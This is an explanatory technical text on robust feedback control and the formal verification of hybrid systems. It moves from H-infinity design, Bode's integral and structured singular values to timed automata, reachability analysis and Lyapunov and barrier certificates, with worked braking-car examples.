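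In *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981), George Zames formulated the reduction of worst-case sensitivity as an optimisation problem and showed that uncertainty about the plant limits what feedback can achieve. The sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L) is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance. Where |S| is 0.1, the loop removes 90 per cent of the disturbance, and where it is 2, the loop doubles it.

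S and T always add up to 1, so a controller cannot make both small at the same frequency. The designer therefore assigns them weights that depend on frequency. For instance, a weight of 100 on S at low frequencies means that the loop must remove 99 per cent of slow disturbances. The weight on T is the bound W on the modelling error. A third weight often limits the commands to what the motors can deliver. H-infinity synthesis then searches for a controller that minimises the norm of the weighted closed loop. If the norm is below 1, the controller meets all the requirements, and by the small-gain theorem the loop is stable for every plant in the uncertainty set.

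Early methods for solving this problem needed a series of ever larger Riccati equations and tended to produce very complicated controllers. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, reduced the work to two equations of the same size as the plant with its weights. For a chosen level γ, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Solve one Riccati equation for the control problem, as if the controller had full information. Call the solution X.
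2. Solve a second one for the estimation problem, and call the solution Y.
3. Check that both solutions exist and are positive semidefinite, and that the largest eigenvalue of XY is below γ².

If all the conditions hold, formulas give a controller that keeps the norm below γ. The controller has as many states as the plant and weights together, so a plant with ten states and weights with four give a controller with fourteen. If a condition fails, no linear controller achieves γ. The software then tries a higher γ and repeatedly narrows the range until it is as close to the optimum as the designer wants. The method also gives a formula for all the controllers that achieve γ, so the designer can choose among them.

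The result resembles an LQG controller, with a filter and a feedback gain, but the filter's equations include the worst disturbance an opponent could choose, whereas LQG assumes random noise. Doyle and colleagues note that the H-infinity controller approaches the LQG one as γ goes to infinity, which removes the limit on the peak. In the LIGO study, adding an H-infinity bound to the LQG problem improved the phase margins.

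The algorithm runs automatically once an engineer has chosen the weights. Kaminer, Khargonekar and Robel used the method to design an autopilot, and they describe converting the specifications into an H-infinity problem as "the most interesting and difficult step". If the weights leave out a possible error, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

No choice of weights can get around a law that Hendrik Bode found decades before H-infinity control. If the loop's response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, as it does in real hardware, then every stabilising controller satisfies

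∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the unstable rates)

An unstable rate p is the real part of an unstable pole, and it means that part of the system grows like eᵖᵗ without control. If the plant and controller are each stable on their own, the right-hand side is zero. The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so any reduction at some frequencies requires amplification at others.

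Suppose feedback halves all disturbances below 10 rad/s, and the hardware limits the feedback's effects to frequencies below 30 rad/s. If the resulting amplification is spread evenly between 10 and 30 rad/s, disturbances in that range grow by 41 per cent. If the plant also has an unstable mode that grows at a rate of 6 per second, they grow by a factor of 3.6.

Stein (2003), the printed version of the 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, compares control design to digging a ditch, where the designer can move the dirt but never get rid of it. Some theorists had argued that this conservation law hardly matters, because a designer can spread the dirt thinly over infinitely many high frequencies. Stein replies that this would require precise control of the loop's response over a huge range of frequencies, and that every physical system has a limit, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, beyond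 which its response is too uncertain for such control.

This explains why people can balance a long stick on a hand but not a short one. A stick of length ℓ falls over at the rate √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so shorter sticks fall faster. But a person's available bandwidth stays at roughly 10 to 15 rad/s.

Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some flight conditions its instability had a rate of 6 per second, like a stick about 30 centimetres long. Stein assumed that |S| rises steadily up to a frequency Ω₁, stays at its peak M until the available bandwidth Ωₐ, and then returns to 1. Bode's integral then gives

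M = exp[ (πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ ]

With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40, the peak is about 1.7. A realisable loop of this shape had a phase margin of at most 35°, but the specification required 45°. Several teams argued for years about whose design was at fault, although a short calculation would have shown that the specification probably could not be met. The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement.

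Grauer rechecked this analysis for NASA with detailed models of the aircraft. The integral held in every version of the loop that Grauer tested, and 40 rad/s was a reasonable figure for the available bandwidth. But this figure came mainly from the actuators and the control law, whereas Stein had attributed it to the aircraft's structure and the computer's sampling rate. Adding a filter that advances the phase had raised the available bandwidth from about 25 to 40 rad/s, so it is not purely a property of the hardware, contrary to Stein's claim.

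Grauer also tried the method on the X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft, which is about half as unstable. An estimate based on the hardware alone put the peak sensitivity too low, but the gain and phase margins Grauer computed directly were acceptable. Bode's law is exact, but calculations that rely on a rough value for the available bandwidth are better for spotting a difficult project early than for setting its final requirements.

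### An H-infinity controller on the Harrier

The Harrier jump jet can direct its engine thrust downwards to hover or backwards to fly like an ordinary jet. A change in thrust or nozzle angle affects speed, height and pitch together, which makes it hard to design a separate control loop for each. In the early 1990s engineers at Cambridge University and Britain's Defence Research Agency designed an H-infinity controller for the aircraft's longitudinal motion.

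*Taking H control into flight* (Hyde and Glover, 1993) describes the method, known as loop shaping. The designer first uses weights to give the plant a suitable response at low and high frequencies, and the H-infinity step then makes the loop as robust as possible. This step represents the plant as a ratio of two stable systems and allows for errors in both. The resulting uncertainty set can include both stable and unstable plants, which is not possible with a stable relative error Δ.

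After piloted simulator tests, the team flew the controller on a two-seat research Harrier. According to FlightGlobal's *Experienced Harrier test pilot John Farley evaluates control concepts*, the computer had full authority over everything except the airbrake, while a safety pilot sat in front with standard controls. Hyde, Glover and Shanks (1995), in *VSTOL first flight on an H∞ control law*, report that the flight was successful and that this and later flights showed the method was practical for systems with several inputs and outputs. They also thought it could shorten design time and improve robustness. These are the designers' own judgements of one research aircraft, but they show that the method could produce a controller fit to fly.

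Much of the work lay outside the H-infinity theory. *Flight Control Systems* describes a "huge gap" between the theory and a control law that engineers could put on an aircraft. The controllers had many states, and it was unclear how to adjust them as flight conditions changed. Each H-infinity guarantee applies to a linear model of one condition, such as hovering, and doesn't cover the change from one controller to another. Hyde explains in *Review of Multivariable Control Applied to the VAAC Harrier* that the team at first simply switched between controllers. Hyde's *H∞ Aerospace Control Design* (1995) has separate chapters on switching, scheduling, controller complexity and anti-windup, which stops a controller from accumulating error while an actuator is at its limit.

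Actuator limits matter most for unstable plants. Take the one-state plant dx/dt = x + u again, and suppose u is limited to ±1. Once x exceeds 1, it keeps growing whatever the controller does, although the linear analysis guarantees stability from every starting state. Limits on how fast an actuator can move have a similar effect. In February 1989 a prototype of Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen, another unstable aircraft, crashed on landing. Stein cites media reports that the hardware worked but the control laws became unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but Stein expected the improvement to be limited, because a controller that uses less actuator speed has less available bandwidth, and by Bode's integral its sensitivity must then be poorer.

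## Several uncertainties at once: structured singular values and integral quadratic constraints

The small-gain theorem treats everything unknown about a plant as one error of limited size, but most plants have several separate unknowns. A car's mass depends on its passengers, its grip depends on the tyres and the road, and its braking force depends on the pads. A single error large enough to cover all three also covers errors that cannot occur, such as worn brake pads whose force changes with the weight of the luggage. A controller designed to handle those errors too is more conservative than it needs to be.

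Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, distinguishes uncertain coefficients in the equations, such as a mass, from unmodelled dynamics, such as vibrations in a part that the equations treat as rigid. The coefficients are real numbers, while unmodelled dynamics can change both the size and the phase of a signal, by different amounts at different frequencies. Doyle notes that a test with one overall bound on these errors can be arbitrarily pessimistic, because a loop can fail it by a wide margin even when no allowed combination of the separate errors makes the loop unstable.

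### Pulling the uncertainties out of the loop

To use the fact that the errors are separate, engineers first redraw the loop. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, do this for a mass attached to a spring and a damper, which is roughly one corner of a car's suspension. Suppose the spring's stiffness is known to within 20 per cent, so that

k = k₀(1 + 0.2δ), with δ between −1 and 1

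At a displacement y, the spring's force is k₀y plus a correction of 0.2 × δ × k₀y. The engineer takes the signal k₀y from the known equations, multiplies it by δ in a separate box, and feeds 0.2 times the result back in as an extra force. The damper and the mass each have their own box.

The rest of the system, M, is completely known and includes the controller. It sends three signals to the boxes and receives three back. The boxes form a matrix Δ with the three δ's on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each error acts only on its own signal. Unmodelled dynamics with several inputs and outputs take up a larger block on the diagonal. Any interconnection of such components can be rearranged this way, so an engineer can describe each part's uncertainty separately and let software assemble M and Δ.

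### The structured singular value

At a given frequency, M is a matrix of complex numbers. If u is the list of signals going into the boxes and v is the list coming out, then u = Mv and v = Δu. When the determinant of I − MΔ is zero, these equations have solutions other than zero, so signals can circulate without any input and the loop is on the edge of instability. The structured singular value μ measures how small an error can cause this:

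μ(M) = 1 / min{ σmax(Δ) : Δ has the given structure and det(I − MΔ) = 0 }

For a diagonal Δ, the size σmax(Δ) is the largest |δ|. If μ is 4, the smallest destabilising error has size 0.25. If no error with the right structure destabilises the loop, μ is 0. If M is stable, the loop is stable for every allowed Δ of size up to 1 exactly when μ is below 1 at all frequencies.

A small example shows how much the structure matters. Suppose there are two uncertain components and

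M = [[0, 10], [0.1, 0]]

M multiplies the second component's output by 10 before it reaches the first, and the first component's output by 0.1 before it reaches the second. When Δ is diagonal, a signal that goes once around the loop passes through both components and both entries of M, so it is multiplied by 10 × δ₁ × 0.1 × δ₂ = δ₁δ₂. The determinant is therefore 1 − δ₁δ₂. It can be zero only if at least one of the errors has size 1 or more, so μ = 1.

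The largest singular value of M is 10, so a test that ignores the structure guarantees stability only for errors smaller than 0.1. This limit would be correct if Δ could be any matrix, because Δ could then have a single entry of 0.1 that feeds the first component's input to the second component's output. M would multiply this signal by 10 and return it at its original size. But the two components are separate, so this path doesn't exist, and the unstructured test is ten times too cautious. With 1,000 and 0.001 in place of 10 and 0.1, the test would be a thousand times too cautious, while μ would still be 1.

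### Rescaling the signals

The 10 and the 0.1 might reflect nothing more than a choice of units. If the engineer measures the first component's signals in units ten times as large, M becomes

DMD⁻¹ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]], with D = [[0.1, 0], [0, 1]]

The largest singular value is now 1, which is the correct answer. The change of units has no effect on a diagonal Δ, because each component's input and output change by the same factor. It would change a Δ with off-diagonal entries, so the unstructured test gives different results before and after the change.

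Every such rescaling gives an upper bound on μ. As Packard and Doyle show, finding the best one is a convex problem, which means that a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. To check whether some rescaling brings the bound below β, the solver looks for a positive definite matrix X, with a block pattern that matches Δ, such that

M\*XM − β²X is negative definite

where M\* is the conjugate transpose of M. This is a linear matrix inequality, a condition on a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns.

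Searching for a destabilising error gives a lower bound. The search may miss the smallest such error, but any error it finds is a concrete counterexample, much like one from a model checker. If the upper bound is 0.8, the loop tolerates every error smaller than 1.25. If the lower bound is 1.3, some error of size 0.77 destabilises it. If 1 lies between the two bounds, the engineer doesn't know whether the loop tolerates all errors of size 1.

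### How hard μ is to compute

Computing μ exactly is NP-hard (Noferini and Poloni, *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited*, 2026), so engineers rely on the bounds. For complex errors, the bounds are usually close to μ. Doyle reported that the upper bound equals μ when there are at most three separate complex blocks, and that extensive experiments had found no case where it was more than about 15 per cent too high. Noferini and Poloni still describe the upper bound as tight in many practical cases.

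Real parameters are harder to handle because treating δ as complex, as the small-gain test does, often makes the bound too high. A constant error in a spring's stiffness, for example, can't shift a signal's phase, but a complex δ can. *μ Analysis with Real Parametric Uncertainty* (Young, Newlin and Doyle, 1991) uses an upper bound that accounts for this difference. When all the errors are real, μ can also jump after an arbitrarily small change in M, which makes it a doubtful measure of robustness. Adding a little complex uncertainty to each parameter removes the jumps, and is realistic because physical components always have some unmodelled dynamics.

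On a 1991 workstation, Young and colleagues could compute bounds for 10 uncertainties in about 10 seconds and for 50 in two to three minutes. When the bounds were too far apart, they halved the range of one parameter and computed bounds for each half, repeating as necessary. With crude bounds, the number of splits grew exponentially, and many problems were unfinished after 1,000 steps. With their best bounds, every test problem finished fairly quickly. They concluded that problems with fewer than 100 real parameters were practical. However, their test problems were random, and some specially constructed problems still take exponential time.

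The condition on μ covers every frequency, but in practice software evaluates the upper bound on a grid of frequencies, as *dkpy* (2025), a paper on a robust-control package for Python, explains. It can therefore miss a narrow peak between two grid points.

### Performance and design

Engineers also want the loop to perform well for every plant in the set. Suppose the specification requires that no disturbance grow on its way to the output. The loop meets this requirement exactly when it remains stable with any stable system of gain at most 1 connected from the output back to the disturbance. The engineer can therefore add this fictitious system to Δ as one more block and compute μ as before. Doyle calls this result "the real payoff" of using μ.

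Designing a controller that makes μ small is harder than checking a given controller. The usual method alternates between finding the best controller for a fixed scaling D, which is an H-infinity problem, and finding the best D for a fixed controller, which is a convex problem. Each step can only improve the result, but the method may settle on a controller and scaling that are not the best overall. Doyle reported success on several examples.

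### Integral quadratic constraints

The tests above assume that the uncertain components are linear and don't change over time. An actuator at its limit breaks the first assumption, and changing road grip breaks the second. Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints, Part I*, developed a test that covers such components too. It keeps the separation into a known linear system, here called G, and a troublesome part Δ, but describes Δ by inequalities that its input v and output w always satisfy. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) has the form

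∫ [v̂; ŵ]\* Π(jω) [v̂; ŵ] dω ≥ 0

Here v̂ and ŵ are the components of the two signals at frequency ω, and the matrix Π specifies the constraint. In the simplest case, Π has 1 and −1 on its diagonal, and the constraint is that the output never has more energy than the input.

A saturating actuator with a limit of 1 passes on any command between −1 and 1 and cuts off larger ones. Its output always has the same sign as its input and is never larger, so w(v − w) is never negative. The integral of w(v − w) over time is therefore never negative either, which is an IQC with

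Π = [[0, 1], [1, −2]]

For a delay of unknown length up to θ₀, the engineer takes w to be the difference between the delayed signal and the original. A delay hardly changes a slow signal but can turn a fast one upside down. At frequencies below π/θ₀,

|ŵ| ≤ 2 sin(θ₀ω/2) |v̂|

and above that |ŵ| can be as large as 2|v̂|. With delays of up to 0.1 seconds, the difference is at most 10 per cent of the signal at 1 rad/s, but it can reach twice the signal above about 31 rad/s. Squaring both sides, multiplying by any non-negative weight that depends on frequency, and integrating gives an IQC for each choice of weight.

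The theorem assumes that G is stable and that Δ has a finite gain and doesn't respond to future inputs. The loop is then stable if three conditions hold:

1. For every τ from 0 to 1, the loop with τΔ in place of Δ is well-posed, meaning that its equations have a unique solution that doesn't depend on future inputs.
2. For every such τ, τΔ satisfies the IQC.
3. For some ε > 0, [G; I]\* Π [G; I] ≤ −εI at every frequency.

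The third condition means that signals passing through G make the integral negative, while the IQC means that signals passing through Δ make it zero or positive. Signals circulating in the loop without any input would have to satisfy both, which is impossible unless they are zero. The factor τ lets the proof start from a loop without Δ, which is stable, and scale Δ up gradually without losing stability. The small-gain theorem is the special case where the IQC limits the gain of Δ.

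### What the test returns

If a component satisfies several IQCs, it also satisfies any sum of them with non-negative weights, so the computer searches for weights that meet the third condition. This condition must hold at infinitely many frequencies, but a standard lemma converts it into one linear matrix inequality in the weights and an additional symmetric matrix P, so no frequency grid is needed.

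If the search succeeds, the solver returns the weights and P, and anyone can check them by substituting them into the inequality. Seiler, Packard and Balas show in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints* that, for the most common kinds of IQC, such a proof also yields a certificate, which is a quadratic function of the state that behaves like stored energy. This function shows, in the time domain, why the loop settles once outside disturbances stop.

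If no weights exist, the real loop may still be stable. Megretski and Rantzer note that some component satisfying all the IQCs would then destabilise the loop, but it need not be the actual one. The engineer can add more facts about the actual component and try again. In one of their examples, a controller with gain k drives a third-order plant through a saturating actuator:

| Facts about the saturation | Gains proved stable |
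|---|---|
| Its output lies between zero and its input | k below 8.12 |
| Its rule also stays the same over time | k below 8.90 |
| Its output also never falls when its input rises, and changes sign with it | every positive k |

The loop is the same in all three rows, so the limits in the first two come entirely from the test. When the loop also has an unknown delay, the small-gain theorem proves stability only for k below 1.37, because it does not use the maximum delay. Adding the IQCs for the delay gives a limit on k that depends on that maximum.

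IQCs can also describe how fast a parameter varies. A constant parameter satisfies more IQCs than one that can change at any moment, and slowly varying parameters have their own set in between. Engineers can look up IQCs for many components. For example, *State Feedback Control of State-Delayed LPV Systems using Dynamic IQCs* (2026) cites libraries of IQCs for time-varying delays. Researchers have also written IQCs for neural networks.

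### Where the uncertainty set comes from

All these tests take the uncertainty set as given. The simplest source for this set is component tolerances. If a supplier promises a stiffness within 10 per cent of the nominal value, the weight on δ is 0.1. But tolerances cover only the parameters in the equations, not any dynamics that the equations leave out.

Experiments on the plant can reveal those dynamics. An engineer can drive several copies of a machine with sine waves, compare their responses with the model, and draw an error bound above the largest difference at each frequency. The engineer must judge how much margin to leave, since another machine, or the same one on a hot day, may differ more.

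Statistical methods replace some of this judgement with a stated probability. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied a plant whose next state is Ax + Bu plus random noise, with A and B unknown. Their method runs N experiments with random commands, fits estimates of A and B by least squares, bounds the errors in the estimates, and designs a controller that stabilises every plant within those bounds. For a plant with n states and p inputs, the error in B is, with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is a chance of failure), no larger than

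16 (σ_w/σ_u) √( (n + 2p) ln(36/δ) / N )

where σ_w and σ_u are the standard deviations of the noise and of the commands. The bound for A is similar but also depends on how strongly the commands and noise excite the plant's least responsive direction. An unstable plant amplifies signals and is therefore easier to identify, although it is harder to control.

Given enough data, the controller's extra cost compared with the best possible controller shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many experiments. The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

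- The plant is linear and does not change.
- Sensors measure the whole state.
- The noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step, and of known strength.
- Every experiment starts from rest, and the fit uses only the last step of each, so that the data points are independent.

The formula is also very cautious. With three states, three inputs, equal noise and command strengths, and a 5 per cent chance of failure, it requires about 1.5 million experiments to bound the error in B by 0.1. In their simulations, Dean and colleagues instead used the bootstrap, which simulates the fitted model many times with fresh noise, refits it each time, and measures how far the new estimates are from the original ones. With enough data, its error estimates were about twice the true errors. But the bootstrap's failure probability is only approximate, and they recommend the proven bounds for critical systems.

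The simulated plant had three weakly coupled, slightly unstable states. After 60 experiments of six steps each, an ordinary LQR design that treated the estimates as exact stabilised the true plant in only about 80 of 100 trials. In the other trials, the user got no warning. With the robust method, the user learns that there is no solution if the errors are too large for the method to guarantee stability. When the ordinary controller worked, however, it often performed better than the robust one.

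The robust method is also more conservative than it needs to be. It uses only the sizes of the errors in A and B, not the fact that these errors are the same at every step. Dean and colleagues suggest that IQCs could exploit this fact. They avoided μ-based design because it is computationally hard and because they knew of no results on how much performance it loses as the errors grow.

### When the plant lies outside the set

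If the real plant lies outside the uncertainty set, the guarantee no longer applies, but the loop may still be stable. The plant's distance from the set doesn't reliably show how close the loop is to instability. In the two-component example, the set contains all errors smaller than 1. Errors of δ₁ = 3 and δ₂ = 0.1 are well outside it, but the loop remains stable because their product is only 0.3. Errors of 1 in both components are only just outside the set, and they bring the loop to the edge of instability.

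The design software cannot detect the problem either. With a 5 per cent chance of failure, the method of Dean and colleagues can produce error bounds that exclude the true plant for up to one data set in twenty. The software reports when the bounds are too wide for it to find a controller, but wrongly narrow bounds make a controller easier to find. It then returns one as usual, with a proof of stability for a set of plants that excludes the real one.

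## Verifying software that controls a physical process

Robust control describes the car by equations and usually treats the controller as one more equation. Real brake software also moves through modes, first warning the driver, then waiting, then braking. A model checker handles such modes well, but the earlier transition system for the brakes left out how long each step takes and how far away the obstacle is. To prove that the software stops the car in time, an engineer needs a model that includes both the modes and the car's motion.

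### Hybrid automata

A hybrid automaton is a transition system in which each mode has its own equations of motion. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) describes its state as the current mode (the discrete part) and a list of real numbers such as distance and speed (the continuous part). The state can change by a flow, in which time passes and the numbers follow the mode's equations, or by a jump, in which the mode changes instantly and some of the numbers may get new values.

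The following automaton describes a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v. The distance is d, in metres, and t is a clock.

| Mode | Motion | The car can stay while | The car can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | d falls at rate v, v is constant | d ≥ 65 | for warning when d = 65, setting t to 0 |
| Warning | d falls at rate v, v is constant, t rises at rate 1 | t ≤ 1 | for braking when t ≥ 0.5 |
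| Braking | d falls at rate v, v falls at rate 5 | v ≥ 0 | for stopped when v = 0 |
| Stopped | Nothing changes | always | never |

The conditions in the third column force a jump, while those in the fourth only permit one. The warning can therefore last anywhere from half a second to a second, and a proof has to cover every duration in that range.

At 20 m/s, the car travels 10 to 20 metres during the warning and 40 metres while braking, so it stops 5 to 15 metres short of the obstacle. At 25 m/s, braking takes 62.5 metres, which leaves only 2.5 metres for the warning, so the car crashes. The design is safe up to about 21 m/s. This calculation is easy because there is only one route through the modes. Real software can cycle through its modes many times and in different orders, so engineers would like an algorithm that decides whether a hybrid automaton can reach a bad state.

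### What an algorithm can decide

Such an algorithm exists for timed automata, in which the only continuous variables are clocks. All the clocks run at the same rate, a jump can reset any of them to zero, and the conditions compare them with constants. Clocks fix a weakness in the earlier model of the brake controller with the restarting sensor, where braking followed an obstacle within two steps but a restart could take four seconds. With a clock that starts when the car sees the obstacle, the engineer can check whether braking always begins within one second. The check fails, and the counterexample now includes the times.

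An engineer could also divide time into ticks and use an ordinary model checker. But the length of a tick has to be chosen in advance, which limits the accuracy of the model, as Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, point out. Their own method keeps time continuous and groups the infinitely many clock readings into finitely many regions. After scaling the model so that every constant is a whole number, they put two sets of readings in the same region if the readings agree on:

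- the whole-number part of each clock, up to the largest constant in any comparison with that clock
- which clocks show exactly a whole number
- the order of the clocks' fractional parts.

The first two facts determine which conditions are true now. The order of the fractional parts determines which clock will reach its next whole number first. For example, readings of 0.3 and 0.7 belong to the same region as 0.1 and 0.2, because in both cases the second clock will reach 1 first. If the model compares one clock with numbers up to 2 and another with numbers up to 1, there are 28 regions. Pairing each mode with each region gives a finite transition system, which a model checker can search in the usual way.

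The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of clocks. For ten clocks and constants up to 10, Alur and Dill's upper bound is about 10²³ regions. The specification also causes difficulty, because the automata method for LTL needs an automaton for the negation of the property. Alur and Dill showed that some timed automata have no negation that is itself a timed automaton, and that it is undecidable whether every behaviour of one timed automaton is also a behaviour of another. Their verification algorithm therefore requires the specification to be a deterministic automaton.

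The universities of Uppsala and Aalborg first released UPPAAL, the best-known tool for timed automata, in 1995. *UPPAAL in a nutshell* (Larsen, Pettersson and Yi, 1997) explains that the tool stores sets of clock readings as simple constraints, such as 3 ≤ x − y ≤ 7. One constraint can cover many regions. UPPAAL originally checked only whether the model can reach a given kind of state, a restriction that Larsen and colleagues call crucial to its efficiency. To check a deadline, the engineer adds a small test automaton that watches the others and enters a bad state if they miss the deadline.

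UPPAAL can prove that braking starts within a second of the warning. It cannot directly prove that the car stops in time, because distance doesn't behave like a clock. Henzinger and colleagues investigated how far the variables can depart from clocks before the problem becomes unsolvable. They allowed each variable's rate to lie anywhere in a fixed interval that depends on the mode. The water in a tank, for example, might fall at 2 to 4 cm/s when a valve is open and rise at 1 to 3 cm/s when it is closed. An algorithm can decide reachability for such automata if they meet two conditions:

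- No condition compares two variables that have different rates.
- Whenever a variable's rate changes, the variable also gets a new value.

Without either condition, the problem is undecidable. Adding a single stopwatch, a clock that the automaton can pause, to a timed automaton is enough to make it undecidable. A brake controller might use a stopwatch to add up how long the brakes have been on. Henzinger and colleagues prove the result by showing that these automata can simulate a two-counter machine, which can run any program. An algorithm for reachability could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

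The braking car doesn't meet the conditions either. When the mode changes from warning to braking, the speed's rate of change goes from 0 to −5, but the speed itself keeps its value. The distance also violates the conditions, because its rate of change depends on another variable. The car can still be verified, as the calculation above shows. Undecidability means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every hybrid automaton, so practical tools may check only a limited number of steps, sometimes return "unknown", or need help from a person.

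### Looking a limited number of steps ahead

Bounded model checking can be applied to physical systems by replacing the SAT solver with an SMT solver, which can also reason about arithmetic. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the missions of a single drone. The model includes the stages of the mission, step-by-step movement through three-dimensional space, and a battery that runs down. The drone fails if it enters an emergency state, from which it can no longer recover safely.

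Ordinary tests of such a mission use a limited number of maps. Ul Ain and colleagues instead leave the obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits as unknowns and use the solver to search for a map, within stated bounds, on which the drone's fixed policy fails. If the solver finds one, it returns the map and the flight path. If none exists, the policy is correct for every map within the bounds. That can be a huge number of maps, since three obstacles on a grid of 4,000 positions can be arranged in about 10.7 billion ways.

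The result applies only to mission lengths and obstacle counts within the bounds checked. If the model represents movement as discrete steps, verification can also miss a collision that happens between two successive positions, unless the engineer adds a check of the path connecting them.

### Pushing sets through the equations

Set propagation follows the motion continuously and over-approximates the reachable set. As Althoff, Frehse and Girard explain in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, this set must account for all admissible inputs and parameters as well as all starting states. A tool begins with a simple set containing the starting states, computes another containing everything reachable in the next short interval, and repeats. If none of the sets contains a bad state, the system is safe for the time they cover. When part of a set meets the condition for a jump,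 the tool must also follow that part into the next mode.

The simplest sets are boxes, which give a range for each variable. They are easy to store but lose the relationships between variables, and the resulting errors can accumulate quickly. Suppose a weight bounces on a spring without friction. On a plot of position against velocity, in suitable units, its state moves around a circle. Suppose each step lasts an eighth of a cycle, which rotates the state by 45°, and position and velocity both start between −1 and 1.

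The starting states form a square. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. The tool then treats the whole box as reachable, rotates it, and draws another box √2 times as wide as the last. After ten steps, the width has grown by a factor of (√2)¹⁰ = 32 and the area by a factor of 1,024. The tool reports that the position may be anywhere between −32 and 32, but it never leaves the range from −√2 to √2, because rotation doesn't change the size of a square. Engineers call this growth the wrapping effect.

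A zonotope avoids the problem here. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to gₘ, and contains every point

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ, with each α between −1 and 1

The starting square has centre (0, 0) and vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). To rotate it, the tool rotates the two vectors, and the result is exact after any number of steps. If disturbances also push the weight, each step adds new vectors. Adding two per step makes 2,002 vectors after a thousand steps, so tools regularly replace many vectors with a few that cover the same region, which brings back some wrapping. For linear systems, a tool can avoid wrapping entirely by computing each set from the starting set instead of from the previous one, but this takes longer.

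Nonlinear equations bend a zonotope into a shape that is not a zonotope. The usual remedy is to approximate the equations with linear ones and enlarge the set by a bound on the approximation error. But a larger set has a larger error, which makes the next set larger still. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues knew of no wrapping-free algorithm for nonlinear systems when they wrote *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis*. In *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper and Althoff (2019) substantially reduced wrapping by using sets that can have curved boundaries.

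### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Set propagation checks a given controller, while Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds all the states from which some controller could keep the system safe, even against the worst disturbance. It works backwards from the unsafe states, much like the model-checking algorithm for "always", which removes the bad states and then the states from which the system cannot avoid them.

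Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin in state x, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the car, it can simply be the distance to the obstacle. The algorithm computes the smallest margin the system will have over the next k steps if the controller makes the best choices u and the disturbance w is as harmful as possible:

V₀(x) = ℓ(x)

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of Vₖ(next state) }

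Suppose the disturbance can set the deceleration anywhere in the earlier range of 5 to 8 m/s², so that a car at 20 m/s may need 40 metres to stop. From 50 metres away, V settles at 10, the gap that remains in the worst case. From 30 metres away, it settles at −10, so no controller can guarantee safety. The calculation also produces a controller, which always picks the command u that attains the maximum.

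As the steps become shorter, the rule turns into a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation that gives the method its name:

min{ ℓ(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) } = 0

where f gives the rates of change of the state, and V equals ℓ at the end of the period.

Software usually solves this equation on a grid. With 100 grid points per dimension, the car's two variables need 10,000 points, which a computer can handle easily. Four variables need 100 million points and six need 10¹², at which size one copy of V would take 8 terabytes at eight bytes per point. A drone has three coordinates for position, three for orientation and six for the corresponding velocities, so it would need 10²⁴ points. The values between grid points are also only approximate, so an engineer has to bound the error to turn the result into a proof.

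### Certificates

A certificate proves a property without computing where the system goes. For stability, the certificate is a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of stored energy that keeps falling until the system reaches its target. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the conditions for a system that moves in steps. If x\* is the target state and g(x) is the state that follows x in the closed loop, then

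V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 in every other state

V(g(x)) < V(x) in every state except x\*

For continuous motion, the last condition becomes dV/dt = ∇V · f(x) < 0. If the conditions hold only in a region around the target, the guarantee covers any set V(x) ≤ c that fits inside the region, because V would have to rise for the state to leave that set.

In the earlier cruise control example, the next error is (1 − pk)e, where e is the current error, k is the controller's setting and p is the strength of the car's response. If V = e², its next value is (1 − pk)²e², which is smaller than e² exactly when pk lies between 0 and 2. If p can be anything from 0.8 to 1.2, k must be positive and below about 1.67, the same limit as before. Because V then falls at every step for any p in that range, the proof also covers a car whose response changes from one step to the next.

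For safety, the certificate is a barrier function B, which separates the starting states from the unsafe ones:

B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state

B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state

dB/dt = ∇B · f(x) ≤ 0 everywhere

B starts at or below zero and never rises, so the system can never reach an unsafe state. In a hybrid automaton, jumps must not increase B either.

For a car that is already braking, take B = v²/10 − d, the stopping distance at 5 m/s² minus the actual distance. A collision means that d is negative, which makes B positive. If the true deceleration is b, then

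dB/dt = −bv/5 + v = v(1 − b/5)

This is never positive when b is at least 5. A car that starts braking from 20 m/s at a distance of 45 metres has B = −5, so it cannot crash. The proof holds for any deceleration of at least 5 m/s², even one that varies with the road's grip.

During the warning, the speed is constant and this B rises. For that mode, the engineer can instead use v²/10 + v(1 − t) − d, which adds the distance the car may still cover before the warning ends and stays constant until then. The jump to braking removes the added term, which is never negative, so B doesn't rise then either.

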